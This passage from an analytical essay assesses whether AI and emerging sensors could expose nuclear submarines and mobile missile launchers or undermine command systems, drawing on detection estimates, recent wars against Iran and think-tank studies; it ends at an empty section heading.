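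Conditions at sea can cancel a gain of 6 decibels. Stefanick cites measurements in which background noise in the deep central part of the South China Sea varied by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. East of Hainan, the island where China bases submarines, small changes in direction altered the loss of sound along its path by 20 to 30 decibels. Noise in the Barents Sea, north of Russia, has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping has increased, which would cancel a 6-decibel improvement in about six years. Temperature and salinity also bend the path of sound. *Climate Change and Military Power*, a 2024 paper on submarine warfare, argues that climate change affects military power partly because a warming ocean changes how sound travels.

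Stefanick reproduces a Chinese naval study's estimates of how far away American sensors could hear a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre passage between Japanese islands that leads to the open Pacific. For a slow submarine, estimates for a large seabed array varied from 5 to 63 kilometres with the conditions and the method of analysis. For an array towed by a ship, they were 1 to 6 kilometres. The seabed array could hear a fast submarine up to 90 kilometres away, so the crew's choice of speed may affect detection more than the searcher's software does.

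Submarines have also become so quiet that they occasionally collide because neither crew has heard the other. In 2009 this happened in the Atlantic to two ballistic missile submarines, Britain's HMS Vanguard and France's Le Triomphant. Stefanick judges that better signal processing is unlikely to make up for this quieting. His review of neural networks in sonar found that they could outperform older classifiers on particular tasks when there was enough training data, and that they worked best when combined with models of ocean physics. The most important case here is a quiet submarine in a changing sea, but the networks performed worse when the signal was weak compared with the noise, and nobody had published a comprehensive test of how well they coped with changing sea conditions.

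### Magnetometers, satellites, drones and antineutrinos

A steel submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and slowing down does not reduce the distortion. A magnetometer can measure it, but the distortion falls with the cube of distance. Stefanick puts the usual detection range at about 1 kilometre and mentions a claim that quantum magnetometers, which use the behaviour of atoms to measure very weak fields, could reach 6 kilometres. The signal at that distance is 1/216 as strong as at 1 kilometre.

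If the claim held up at sea, an aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour could detect submarines up to 6 kilometres away on either side and so cover 6,000 square kilometres an hour, 30 times as much as one of the attack submarines in the earlier example. But a more sensitive instrument also picks up more interference from rocks, waves and other metal objects, and a decoy would only have to imitate a very faint signal. The aircraft would also have to fly low over waters that Russia or China defends. Machine learning may help to separate the signal from the interference. The US Navy has given Charles River Analytics a contract worth nearly $1 million to develop this, according to the trade publication Ocean Science & Technology. *Schrodinger's Technology Is Here and Not* (Rand, 2023) examines the social and technical reasons why quantum sensing has attracted so much interest.

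Satellites can cover far more ocean. Radar cannot detect a deep submarine directly, but it can sometimes detect the disturbance that a moving submarine creates at the surface. American and Soviet scientists put a lot of effort into this method from the 1970s. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick quotes, much as in published American work, the chance of detection drops sharply when the wind is strong or the submarine is slow or deep, and a ballistic missile submarine on patrol is usually both slow and deep.

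Laser detection, or lidar, fires pulses of light into the water and measures what comes back. Clouds block the light, and they cover between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Lidar also needs a lot of power. A satellite in low orbit moves about 7,000 metres a second, so it would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide three times as it passed over. Stefanick calculates that this would take a laser of about 2 kilowatts, which would cover only a thin line beneath the satellite. On the same figures, a strip 1 kilometre wide would need about 200 kilowatts, and every object similar in size to a submarine would set off a false alarm.

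Underwater drones could avoid having to search for a submarine by following it from the moment it left port. American attack submarines did this during the Cold War to Soviet submarines, which were then much louder. A drone would need to be quiet, at least as fast as its target and able to keep going for weeks. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power source. Before running out of energy, the drone could travel for 29 hours at 19 kilometres an hour, covering 560 kilometres, or for 12 or 13 days at 9.3 kilometres an hour, covering about 2,780 kilometres.

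Following a submarine for a 77-day patrol would therefore take at least seven drones in succession, even at the lower speed. Nobody could predict where each handover would happen, so replacements would have to be waiting everywhere. If drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, Stefanick calculates that covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them. Better AI would help a drone navigate and follow a faint sound, but it would not give the drone more fuel or let it call for a replacement without making noise. Drones near a port have a much easier task because the submarine's exit point is known, but the defender also knows where to look for them.

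The reactors in nuclear submarines also emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through seawater almost unimpeded. Crews cannot block them, but detectors rarely catch them. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, calculates what a detector holding 20,000 tonnes of liquid in the Strait of Gibraltar would record as a submarine with a 100-megawatt reactor passed at 18 knots. During the six-hour passage, it would record an average of 1.6 antineutrinos from the submarine and 0.1 false signals from other sources. If operators raised the alarm at two signals, they would detect about half of these submarines. If they checked every six-hour period in turn, they would also have about eight false alarms a year.

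A slower submarine needs less reactor power. In Hallsjö's simplest model the signal falls with the square of speed, so at 5 knots it would drop to about 0.12 antineutrinos per passage, no more than the background. Covering the wide gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain would take about 133 detectors to match the performance of the one at Gibraltar. Even a perfect barrier would show only that a reactor had crossed a line, not whose reactor it was or where it went next. After six hours the area in the first table would again be too large to attack.

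### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*, 2026), Eli Sanchez of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveys the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines. He concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that the improvement is incremental. He considers a serious threat to ballistic missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

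The abstract of Sanchez's talk *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* describes order-of-magnitude estimates of whether quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors, advanced acoustic sensors and lidar could come close to meeting the requirements for finding these submarines. He ruled out quantum and advanced acoustic sensors because they do not address what limits detection today, and space-based sensors and lidar because they would need technical advances far beyond what seems plausible. Such estimates are good for ruling out technologies that fall short by a factor of a thousand, but less useful when the shortfall is a factor of three. His conclusion about AI is the least certain because it also relies on unclassified research, while navies keep their best recordings and algorithms secret.

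Researchers at the Australian National University reached a very different conclusion in 2020, forecasting that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s. Williams (2020), *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, published by the university, discusses why this matters for nuclear deterrence. The researchers expected progress in many kinds of sensing, some of it perhaps unforeseen, over a longer period than Stefanick's twenty years. That is a reasonable argument against treating submarines as permanently safe. But the forecast does not identify a sensor that could find a slow, deep submarine from far away, and the estimates for known sensors suggest that this is the difficult part.

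David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, thinks AI is already making the ocean transparent. He attributes this to the combination of AI with large numbers of autonomous vessels. Hundreds of drones could share what they observe, he says, and AI could combine weak signals into a confident detection, work without tiring and learn to predict where submarines go.

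Combining signals from several sensors can make a detection much more reliable. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that a submarine is in a given patch of sea, and that each of three sensors detects a submarine half the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. One alarm raises the probability that a submarine is there to about 1 in 200, two raise it to about 1 in 5, and three to about 93%. However, if a submarine is there, all three sensors will detect it only one time in eight. The calculation also assumes that the sensors make independent mistakes, but a decoy that plays a recording of a submarine could fool several acoustic sensors at once. All three sensors also have to be close enough to detect the submarine.

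In 2025 the press reported a Chinese simulation in which a submarine had only a 5% chance of escaping an AI-directed search. Such a result depends heavily on where the simulated search begins. Finding a submarine with helicopters and buoys is far easier when its rough position is already known than when a navy has to search millions of square kilometres. Even if the chance of catching each submarine were 95%, the chance of catching all of eight submarines would be only 66%, assuming the chances are independent.

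*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an online essay by Pimpale, argues more directly that AI could make submarines vulnerable. It supposes that by the mid-2030s AI will have made research, design and production so much cheaper that the United States or China could afford huge constellations of surveillance satellites. It also points out that only a handful of submarines would be at sea if a surprise attack came in peacetime.

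More satellites would shorten the time between passes over the same patch of ocean. If a satellite passed every six minutes instead of every six hours, a submarine at 5 knots could move only half a nautical mile between passes, and the area of uncertainty would shrink by a factor of 3,600. But this only helps if each pass has some chance of detecting the submarine. If a slow, deep submarine leaves no measurable trace at the surface, even thousands of satellites will miss it, and each one will add false alarms. Pimpale's point about peacetime numbers does not depend on satellites and is harder to answer.

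### The same technology in the defender's hands

A navy can also use better sensors to protect its submarines. Stefanick argues that the defender will usually gain more from them than the attacker, because it works close to its own shore. It can lay cabled sensors on the seabed, recharge drones at docking stations and use active sonar without worrying about revealing its position. It can also record local waters continuously and knows which vessels are its own, so it has better data for training neural networks.

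Russia and China keep many of their submarines in defended seas, known as bastions. An attack submarine that enters one searches for its target while the defender searches for the intruder. Suppose the intruder would take an average of 60 days to find its target, and the defender's sensors would take an average of 20 days to find the intruder. Stefanick uses a standard result for competing random searches, in which each side's chance of succeeding first is proportional to its rate of success. The intruder then has a 75% chance of being found before it finds its target. If the defender doubles its sensors and halves its time to 10 days, that chance rises to 86%.

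Even if the intruder finds its target and starts to follow it, the target can lead it past a known group of sensors. The defender can also lay mines and send out decoys. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises Surrogat, a drone meant to imitate a submarine, with a stated range of about 1,400 kilometres. Generative AI could produce more convincing false signals, but Stefanick expects only a modest benefit because playing a recording through a loudspeaker already works fairly well.

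In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi, about $300 million, over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Asia Times describes the network as a challenge to American and allied submarines in the South China Sea and the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* reports that China plans a five-layer system reaching across several seas and oceans. In the seas near China, the network mainly endangers attack submarines hunting Chinese missile submarines. American missile submarines do not need to go there. To threaten them, China would have to build and maintain a far larger system in distant waters, where the United States could detect the construction and interfere with the system.

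Chinese naval officers have also called for equipment to disrupt or destroy American surveillance systems in space, at sea and under water, according to a study by Ryan Martinson of the US Naval War College, summarised in Erickson (2025). They reason that the whole system may stop working if enough of its parts fail.

Stefanick's argument has two limits. He considers a long crisis or war, in which the defender has time to send out its submarines, deploy decoys and hunt for intruders. A surprise attack would leave much less time for these measures. He also expects the rival powers' technology to improve roughly in parallel. If one state had a large lead in AI, it might find a weakness that the other did not know about and could not quickly correct. The defender would keep the geographic advantages he describes, since cables, docking stations and friendly aircraft do not depend on having the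 best algorithms, but it could no longer be confident that it knew which signals to hide.

### Which fleets are most exposed

Having more submarines at sea makes it much harder to find them all, unless one flaw exposes the whole class. An attacker with an independent 50% chance of finding each of eight submarines would find all eight only 0.4% of the time. If better technology raised that chance to 90%, the attacker would find all eight 43% of the time.

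The American fleet is the least exposed. It usually has at least six submarines at sea. They are probably the quietest in the world and have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Stefanick expects them to remain essentially invulnerable on patrol for at least the next twenty years.

Russia's newest submarines may be nearly as quiet, but their patrol areas are smaller and close to NATO members. Finland joined the alliance in 2023, which put Russia's most sensitive northern submarine bases within 200 kilometres of NATO territory. Russia protects its submarines mainly by defending the sea around them, which ties up ships, aircraft and attack submarines.

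Britain and France have quiet submarines and easy access to the Atlantic, but each may have only one at sea. An enemy that followed that submarine out of port would not have to search for any others. Both navies therefore depend heavily on getting each boat out undetected. If a submarine was followed but then evaded its pursuer for a single day, it would regain most of its protection.

China is the most exposed of the five in peacetime. It keeps about one missile submarine on patrol, its older ones are noisier than American boats, and the routes from its coastal seas to the open Pacific pass through straits that the United States and Japan watch. Its submarines can avoid the straits by staying in the bastion. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were quiet enough that the Navy could not be highly certain of finding them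 once a crisis began. He wanted American submarines to follow every one from the start of its patrol. China could make that much harder by sending several to sea at once. The United States would then also have to divert attack submarines it would need for a war over Taiwan.

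## Whether AI can find mobile missile launchers

Russia has about 198 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles and China about 132, so an attacker who could neutralize their submarines and silos would still have to find these vehicles. A launcher in the open is much easier to detect than a submarine, because seawater blocks light and radar. But from above, the launcher can look much like other heavy trucks, and its crew can drive it into a tunnel.

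### From image to strike

A hunt starts with an image from a satellite, aircraft or drone. A program searches the image for shapes that resemble a launcher and flags the most likely ones. An analyst or another sensor then checks these more closely. If an object is a launcher, the attacker must track it until a weapon arrives, then work out whether the weapon destroyed it.

AI helps most with recognising launchers in images, which used to take a great deal of labour. In the Second World War, the Allies searched aerial photographs for the launch sites of Germany's V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets. The pseudonymous blogger secretaryrofdefenserock writes in *Square Peg in a Round Hole* that Allied aircraft took more than 1.25 million of these photographs in eleven months, and that staff made over 4 million prints to study. At half a metre per pixel, an image of all of China would have about 38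 trillion pixels, and a 20-metre launcher would be 40 pixels long. Software with enough computing power could search such an image every hour, which no team of analysts could do.

AI can also combine sightings with road maps and radio signals to predict where a launcher has gone. But it cannot shorten the wait for the next image or the missile's flight time, which determine how large an area the attacker has to search.

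The table shows what happens if a launcher drives off at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction. It assumes a country about the size of China, with a million trucks spread evenly over 10 million square kilometres, and nuclear warheads that each destroy any launcher within 3 kilometres.

| Time since last image | Farthest the launcher can be | Area to search (square kilometres) | Other trucks in that area | Warheads needed to cover it |
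|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 | 3 or 4 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 | 130 | 45 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,030 | 500 | 180 |
| 6 hours | 240 km | 181,000 | 18,000 | 6,400 |

The real search may be easier, since a heavy vehicle needs roads or firm ground and its crew may stay where they are. But even if an attacker knew where all 198 Russian launchers were when it fired its intercontinental missiles, it would need about 8,900 warheads to cover everywhere the launchers could go during the half-hour flight. That is more than twice as many as all nine nuclear states combined had deployed in January 2026. To use fewer, the attacker would have to track each launcher continuously and redirect its warheads in flight, or have drones, aircraft or short-range missiles close by.

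### The false-alarm problem

Suppose 100 launchers are on the roads among a million ordinary trucks, and a program detects 99% of the launchers and mistakes only 0.1% of the trucks for launchers. It will flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 trucks, so only about 9% of the vehicles it flags are launchers. An attacker who fired at every flagged vehicle would fire at about ten trucks for every launcher.

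A second check that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes would narrow the targets to 98 launchers and one truck. But the attacker would then have missed two launchers instead of one, and each further check would remove false targets at the risk of discarding real ones. The mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because a truck carrying a long pipe may look like a launcher in both pictures.

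Knowing where to look can help as much as a better program. If the attacker knows which bases and roads the launchers use, and only 10,000 trucks travel there, the same program raises 10 false alarms instead of 1,000, and 91% of its alarms are real. This works only while the launchers stay where the attacker expects them.

The defender can add false targets by building decoys. If 300 decoys passed both checks as often as real launchers, the attacker's final list would contain 98 launchers, 294 decoys and one ordinary truck. About three out of four targets would be fake.

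### Radar satellites, tunnels and attacks on satellites

Ordinary cameras need daylight and clear skies. Radar satellites send out microwaves and build an image from the echoes, so they also work at night and through cloud. Some can detect a moving vehicle because its motion changes the frequency of the echo, but this method doesn't work on a parked launcher.

A satellite in low orbit can observe a given place for only a few minutes at a time. Its path is predictable, so launcher crews can move while it is elsewhere. Ten times as many satellites would cut a one-hour gap between passes to about six minutes. A launcher could then travel only a tenth as far between passes, which would shrink the area to search by a factor of 100. AI makes a constellation that large more useful because it can search the images quickly.

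Even constant coverage would not reveal a launcher in a tunnel or under a bridge. Special netting can scatter radar waves, and cheap metal reflectors can imitate the echo of a vehicle. The defender can also jam, blind or destroy the satellites. If it disables half of them, the average gap in coverage doubles and the area to search quadruples. But attacking satellites could start the war the defender hopes to deter, so it may wait until fighting has begun.

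### The Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq fired 88 Scud ballistic missiles during the 1991 Gulf War. It had roughly 36 mobile launchers, and the American-led coalition controlled the air within days. According to secretaryrofdefenserock's account of the US Air Force's official survey and other studies, the coalition quickly destroyed or disabled 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq, but Iraq never tried to use them.

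The mobile launchers were harder to find. In an American test before the war, crews spotted a launcher less than half the time even when they had its exact coordinates, and could hardly find one unless its missile was upright. During the war, pilots saw 42 launches but could keep track of the launch site well enough to attack in only eight cases. Low cloud often hid the launchers.

Aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 mobile launchers, nearly three times as many as Iraq had. The US Defense Intelligence Agency later could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Almost all the targets seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that gave off similar heat.

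The hunt still had some effect. Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first ten days and 1.3 a day over the next thirty, though launches increased again in the last two weeks. The survey attributed the decline to disrupted supply routes and the danger to launch crews, not to the loss of launchers. Frightening crews into hiding is useful against conventional missiles because it reduces the damage they do each day. It is much less useful against a nuclear force because a crew that delays its launch can still destroy a city later.

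### Israel's campaign of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 with better sensors, years of intelligence work and armed drones that could stay overhead for hours. *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, a study by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, reports that the drones kept a constant presence over parts of Iran and struck some launchers shortly before they could fire. JNS's *IAF strikes Quds Force command centers in Iran* reports that the Israeli military claimed on 16 June to have destroyed more than 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total.

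The drones could do this only because Iran's air defences had failed. The IDF's *Over 70 Iranian Aerial Defense Missile Batteries Have Been Struck* (17 June 2025) describes about five waves of strikes against these defences. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) notes that the failure surprised many observers. Israel lost no crewed aircraft in the campaign.

Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation against Israel, and later waves contained only tens. *Race to the Bottom*, from the newsletter missilematters, calls Israel's campaign arguably the first air campaign to destroy mobile launchers in large numbers. Yet it estimates that Iran still fired 500 to 600 ballistic missiles over the twelve days, including salvos of 40 to 50 several days into the war.

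Israel might have destroyed more launchers. In *Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions*, an analysis for the defence publisher Janes, Binnie pointed out that Israel did not at first attack all the known missile bases within range and spent some of its effort on targets that posed no immediate threat. The survival of two-thirds of the launchers is therefore not a reliable measure of how well they could hide.

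### The campaign of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. For *Inside the Israeli Air Force's hunt for Iran's launchers*, JNS interviewed a drone operator who had flown a drone to a launch site in central Iran on the first morning. It arrived three hours after the attack began, and on the way he saw two missiles take off. Two more were standing upright, ready to launch within seconds. Another drone attacked first and missed, and then his hit. Both drones missed the next launcher, but he destroyed it on a second attempt before it fired.

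Most launchers stayed in tunnels inside mountains and came out for only a few minutes to fire. Drones waited over the exits, while fighter jets bombed the tunnels to trap the launchers inside. Analysts planned each day's attacks by watching which sites were still firing. The crews credited their results to this intelligence work and to persistence, so the campaign tested launcher hunting in general and shows little about how much AI adds.

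Iran's fire fell sharply. The United Arab Emirates detected 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days and 24 in the next three. But *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives reasons for the decline besides lost launchers. Strikes on Iran's leaders may have disrupted its command, and Iran may have been saving missiles and keeping its launchers out of danger. The missiles and drones it still fired hit military bases, energy plants and data centres in the Gulf.

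The number of launchers that survived is disputed. The American estimates come from three news reports that rely on anonymous officials: *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues at CNN; *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months*, reprinted from the Washington Post in The Philadelphia Inquirer; and *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, reprinted from the New York Times in The Irish Times.

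| Date in 2026 | Claimant | Claim | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Israeli Air Force | over 300 launchers destroyed | missilematters |
| 15 March | Israeli military | 70% of launchers disabled | CSIS |
| 23 March | Israeli Air Force | about 335 launchers, roughly 70% of launch capacity, out of use | JNS |
| Early April | Israeli military officials | 20–25% of launchers operational, leaving out buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
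| Early April | US intelligence | about half of launchers intact, perhaps including buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
| 7 May | A US official | about 75% of mobile launchers retained | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Mid-May | US intelligence | about 70% of mobile launchers still in the field | The Irish Times |

The Israeli claims imply that Iran started the war with about 480 launchers, so 300 would be nearly two-thirds of them. Israel claimed those 300 in the first five days and only about 35 more in the next 19. Perhaps the early strikes hit launchers at known sites and the rest were much harder to find, or perhaps Israel later withdrew some doubtful claims. Israel's claim from June 2025 implies that Iran had about 360 launchers before the earlier war. Either Iran replaced all its losses and added more launchers within eight months, or at least one of the Israeli estimates was wrong.

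Much of the disagreement in April was about what to count. Israel's figure means that 96 to 120 of 480 launchers could still fire, and the American figure means that about 240 still existed. Both could be right if 120 to 144 launchers were intact but trapped underground.

The higher American figures in May are harder to explain. Digging out trapped launchers would raise the total only if the April estimate had excluded some of them, and Britzky and colleagues reported that it might have included them. Iran may also have repaired or replaced launchers, or American analysts may have found that earlier strikes did less damage than they had thought. The figures may not cover the same equipment, because the April figure was for missile launchers and the May figures were for mobile launchers. The Pentagon's chief spokesman called the April report "completely wrong", and the White House rejected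 the May estimates.

The evidence about the tunnels is better. According to The Irish Times, the Pentagon sealed the entrances at many sites instead of trying to destroy what was inside, because it had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. By May, American intelligence judged that about 90% of Iran's underground missile sites were partly or fully operational. *Iran khai quật kho vũ khí ngầm*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha, relayed a CNN analysis of satellite images which found that Iran had used bulldozers and trucks to reopen 50 of the 69 entrances hit at 18 bases.

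A launcher behind a blocked entrance cannot fire until the entrance is cleared, so burying it is as effective as destroying it if the attacker can keep it trapped. But Iranian crews cleared entrances under bombardment, which allowed Iran to keep firing throughout the war, and most of the remaining entrances reopened after the ceasefire of 7 April. To disarm a nuclear state this way, an attacker would have to find every entrance and watch it until the war ended.

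Later assessments suggest that Iran continued to recover. In August, *Israel 'shocked' by speed of Iran's military recovery* (Jeffay, 2026) reported that the pace had surprised Israeli officials. In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* cited an intelligence estimate of at least 1,700 remaining ballistic missiles. An American estimate from the same month was 1,500 to 2,500, though World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026) noted that the agencies had little confidence in it. These estimates count missiles, most of which need a launcher to be fired. In Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*, a former CIA analyst said such estimates can be very uncertain even with all the classified information. An attacker trying to disarm Iran would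 have the same difficulty knowing whether it had succeeded.

### Russia, China and North Korea

Armed drones are slow and easy to shoot down, so they can wait over tunnel exits only if the enemy's air defences have collapsed. Russia and China have much stronger defences than Iran had, and China is about six times the size of Iran and Russia about ten times. secretaryrofdefenserock thinks the United States had far too few Reaper drones to watch even a fraction of Iran's launch areas continuously.

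North Korea resembles Iran more closely. It has a weak air force, mountainous terrain and many tunnels. It is also less than a tenth of Iran's size, so drones and satellites could watch its roads much more closely. However, it already has nuclear weapons, and its shorter-range missiles can reach South Korea and Japan. An attacker would have to find the launchers for those missiles as well as the ones for intercontinental missiles.

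Israel said it had disabled 70% of Iran's launchers by the sixteenth day of the war. A nuclear state that realised it was under attack could fire within minutes or hours. Against a nuclear state, the Israeli drone operator would have been far too late both when he reached his first target, three hours after the attack began, and when he made his second attempt at the launcher that both drones had missed.

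A missed launcher could also do much more damage. The Iranian missiles he was hunting each carried about a tonne of explosive, while a 425-kiloton Chinese warhead is about 425,000 times as powerful. If an attacker disabled 70% of the mobile launchers in Russia and China, about 59 Russian and 40 Chinese launchers could still fire. To have an even chance of destroying all 132 Chinese launchers, the attacker would need a 99.5% chance of destroying each one, assuming the chances are independent.

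Some differences would help the attacker. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher without landing close to it, and in peacetime many launchers are in garages whose positions the attacker knows. The United States has also studied Russian and Chinese forces for decades. Long and Green similarly argued that the Scud hunt was a poor guide to what American intelligence could do against a nuclear force. The attacker's best opportunity would therefore be a surprise attack before the launchers dispersed. A government that feared such an attack could remove much of that advantage by keeping more launchers in the field.

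### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

The attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 showed that an attacker does not always need control of the air. Ukraine's security service spent 18 months planning it and brought small armed drones within range by hiding them in cargo trucks. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article on what this attack and Israel's campaign mean for nuclear forces, puts the number of aircraft hit at 40. They included Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which Russia will struggle to replace.

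The article also cites expert estimates that Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers. Satellite images confirmed the destruction of only about a tenth of the heavy bomber fleet. The higher estimate includes damaged aircraft and is a percentage of only the bombers that were fit to fly.

Ukraine used conventional weapons against bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Russia was using these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, and it still had its submarines, silos and mobile launchers. It might react very differently if it believed an enemy was trying to destroy its whole nuclear force.

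The bombers were also parked in the open at known airfields, so Ukraine did not have to search for them. Israel smuggled drones into Iran before attacking it. An attacker could use the same method against launcher garrisons, and AI might let the drones find their targets when the defender jams their radio links. It would be much harder to do this at every garrison in a country as large as China without anyone discovering a single truck, and the drones would miss any launcher that had already left.

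### The dispute over China's launchers

CSIS argues that China's nuclear force is less likely to survive an attack than its rapid growth suggests. The article adapts a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang published in 2020, and calculates how many missiles would survive an American first strike on China's current force and on the one it might have in 2035.

On these calculations, none of China's silos would survive today, and only two or three silo missiles would survive in 2035. According to the article, China's submarines are also unlikely to be safe or in range of most of the United States, so its retaliation would depend mainly on its mobile launchers. In peacetime, very few of them would survive. In the model, they move to underground sites during a crisis, which gives American sensors several chances to detect them on the way. Even if a much larger force were on high alert in the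 2030s, at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads would be left.

The crisis result assumes that American surveillance continues to improve and that China does not get better at hiding its launchers. China could, however, change how it disperses them and build more tunnels and decoys. The silo result depends on China not launching on warning. China had only three early-warning satellites when the article appeared, but it could develop the ability to do so.

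The article also gives reasons why the United States could not safely exploit this weakness. If the United States kept half its deployed warheads in reserve to deter Russia, an attack on China would use up too many of the rest. It would then also need conventional cruise missiles, but a war might already have depleted them, and they could not reach the silo fields deep inside China. The United States also could not count on controlling the air over China the way Israel controlled it over Iran.

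The article also treats underground launch sites as vulnerable because the United States has shown that it can hit them or block access to them. The 2026 war makes this argument less convincing. American and Israeli aircraft blocked most of Iran's tunnel entrances while they controlled the air, but Iran still reopened enough of them to keep firing. China could also reopen its tunnels, and its air defences would make it much harder for an attacker to return and block them again.

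Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons could still devastate American cities, but CSIS points out that advocates of missile defence think future systems should be able to stop an attack of about that size. An American president who relied on this would need the hunt to leave no more surviving launchers than the model predicts, and the defence to stop nearly all of their warheads the first time it was used against a real attack.

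## Whether a large AI lead could defeat the rest of a nuclear deterrent

An attacker that misses some submarines or mobile launchers can still try to prevent retaliation. It can hit silos before the victim decides to fire, kill the leaders who would order a launch, cut the links that would carry the order, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that a state with a large lead in AI could combine these methods with better sensors and disarm a nuclear rival. His scenario takes place in the mid-2030s, when AI does most routine office work and programming, and either the United States or China is well ahead in AI.

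### Firing before the warheads land

A victim launching on warning must complete a chain of steps, from detecting the attack to getting its missiles clear of the first explosions, and a delay at any step delays the rest. Lieber and Press assumed that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand a warning and respond. An intercontinental missile's half-hour flight would leave them some time to spare. But according to Pimpale, a missile fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast could reach a target 3,000 kilometres inland in 10 minutes, and a coastal target in less than five.

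A submarine strike on China's silos needs no AI, and Pimpale considers it the most achievable part of a first strike. Firing two warheads at each of the roughly 343 silos would take 686, about the full load of eight American submarines. The United States usually has eight to ten at sea across two oceans, and the more of them it moved towards China, the more likely China would be to notice. AI could help plan the attack and hide the preparations, but it could not make a submarine near a hostile coast any quieter.

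The victim can try to decide faster, which makes a mistake more likely. In 1980, a caller told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that hundreds of Soviet missiles were on their way. A minute before he planned to call the president, he learned that the report was false. In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for an American attack (World Economic Forum, 2018). Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly treated the warning as a false alarm.

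Better software may not make warnings of a nuclear attack safe to act on. Suppose a country has a 1 in 1,000 chance of suffering a nuclear attack in any year, and a 1 in 50 chance of a false alarm convincing enough to reach its leader. About 95% of the alarms that reach the leader would be false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, two-thirds of the alarms reaching the leader would still be false.

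Governments can also wait for proof of an attack before retaliating. An American presidential directive of 1981 said that the United States would not rely on launching missiles irrevocably on a warning alone, and in 1997 a senior official said its policy was to confirm an attack by detonations before retaliating. Pimpale thinks this is probably still the policy. The United States can wait because it expects its submarines to survive. If submarines became easier to find, waiting would become more dangerous and leaders would have more reason to act on an unconfirmed warning. Russia and China already seem to be moving toward acting on warning. A Chinese military document that Pimpale quotes allows for retaliation before the enemy's warheads explode.

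### Leaders and communications

A decapitation strike aims to kill a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. Capitals are easy to hit, but the nuclear powers have backup arrangements, so Pimpale expects such a strike only to delay retaliation. He guesses the delay would be about 10 minutes, while officers confirmed that their leaders were dead and took over. The strike would also kill many civilians and the leaders who could surrender.

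Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that they might survive a direct nuclear hit, so finding them might not be enough to destroy them. AI would help more against command posts on trucks and aircraft, which an attacker has to track.

The communications network offers more targets. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, according to Lalwani, and the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says the Air Force alone owns over 100. Many separate systems are harder to disable completely, but they give an intruder more places to look for a weakness.

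Silos are the hardest part of the force to cut off because their orders can travel through buried cables. Submarines are easier to cut off because only very low radio frequencies reach them under water, and the ground stations that transmit these are large and easy to find. American aircraft can also transmit to submarines by trailing a long antenna, but the United States stopped keeping them constantly in the air in 1991, and their signal has only about a ninth of the power of a ground station's.

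An attacker might delay a launch order to submarines, perhaps for hours, but finding the submarines would probably take weeks, even with much better sonar. British submarine commanders also carry a letter of instructions from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. Delay is more useful against mobile launchers, because drones and aircraft could reach them in that time.

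Pimpale thinks AI would help most directly with cyberattacks on nuclear command networks. In 2026 he cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a demonstration that AI can find software flaws. Winter-Levy agrees that this is the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, but he expects an attacker to gain time at best. The attacker would need lasting access to some of the world's best-protected networks and could not test its methods on the real systems. A defender who discovered the intrusion could also take it for the start of a first strike. Defenders can use AI to look for and repair the same flaws, and can keep some links that use different software or none. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that, besides new equipment, modernising American nuclear command requires urgent attention to who governs it and how the military adopts new technology.

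### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

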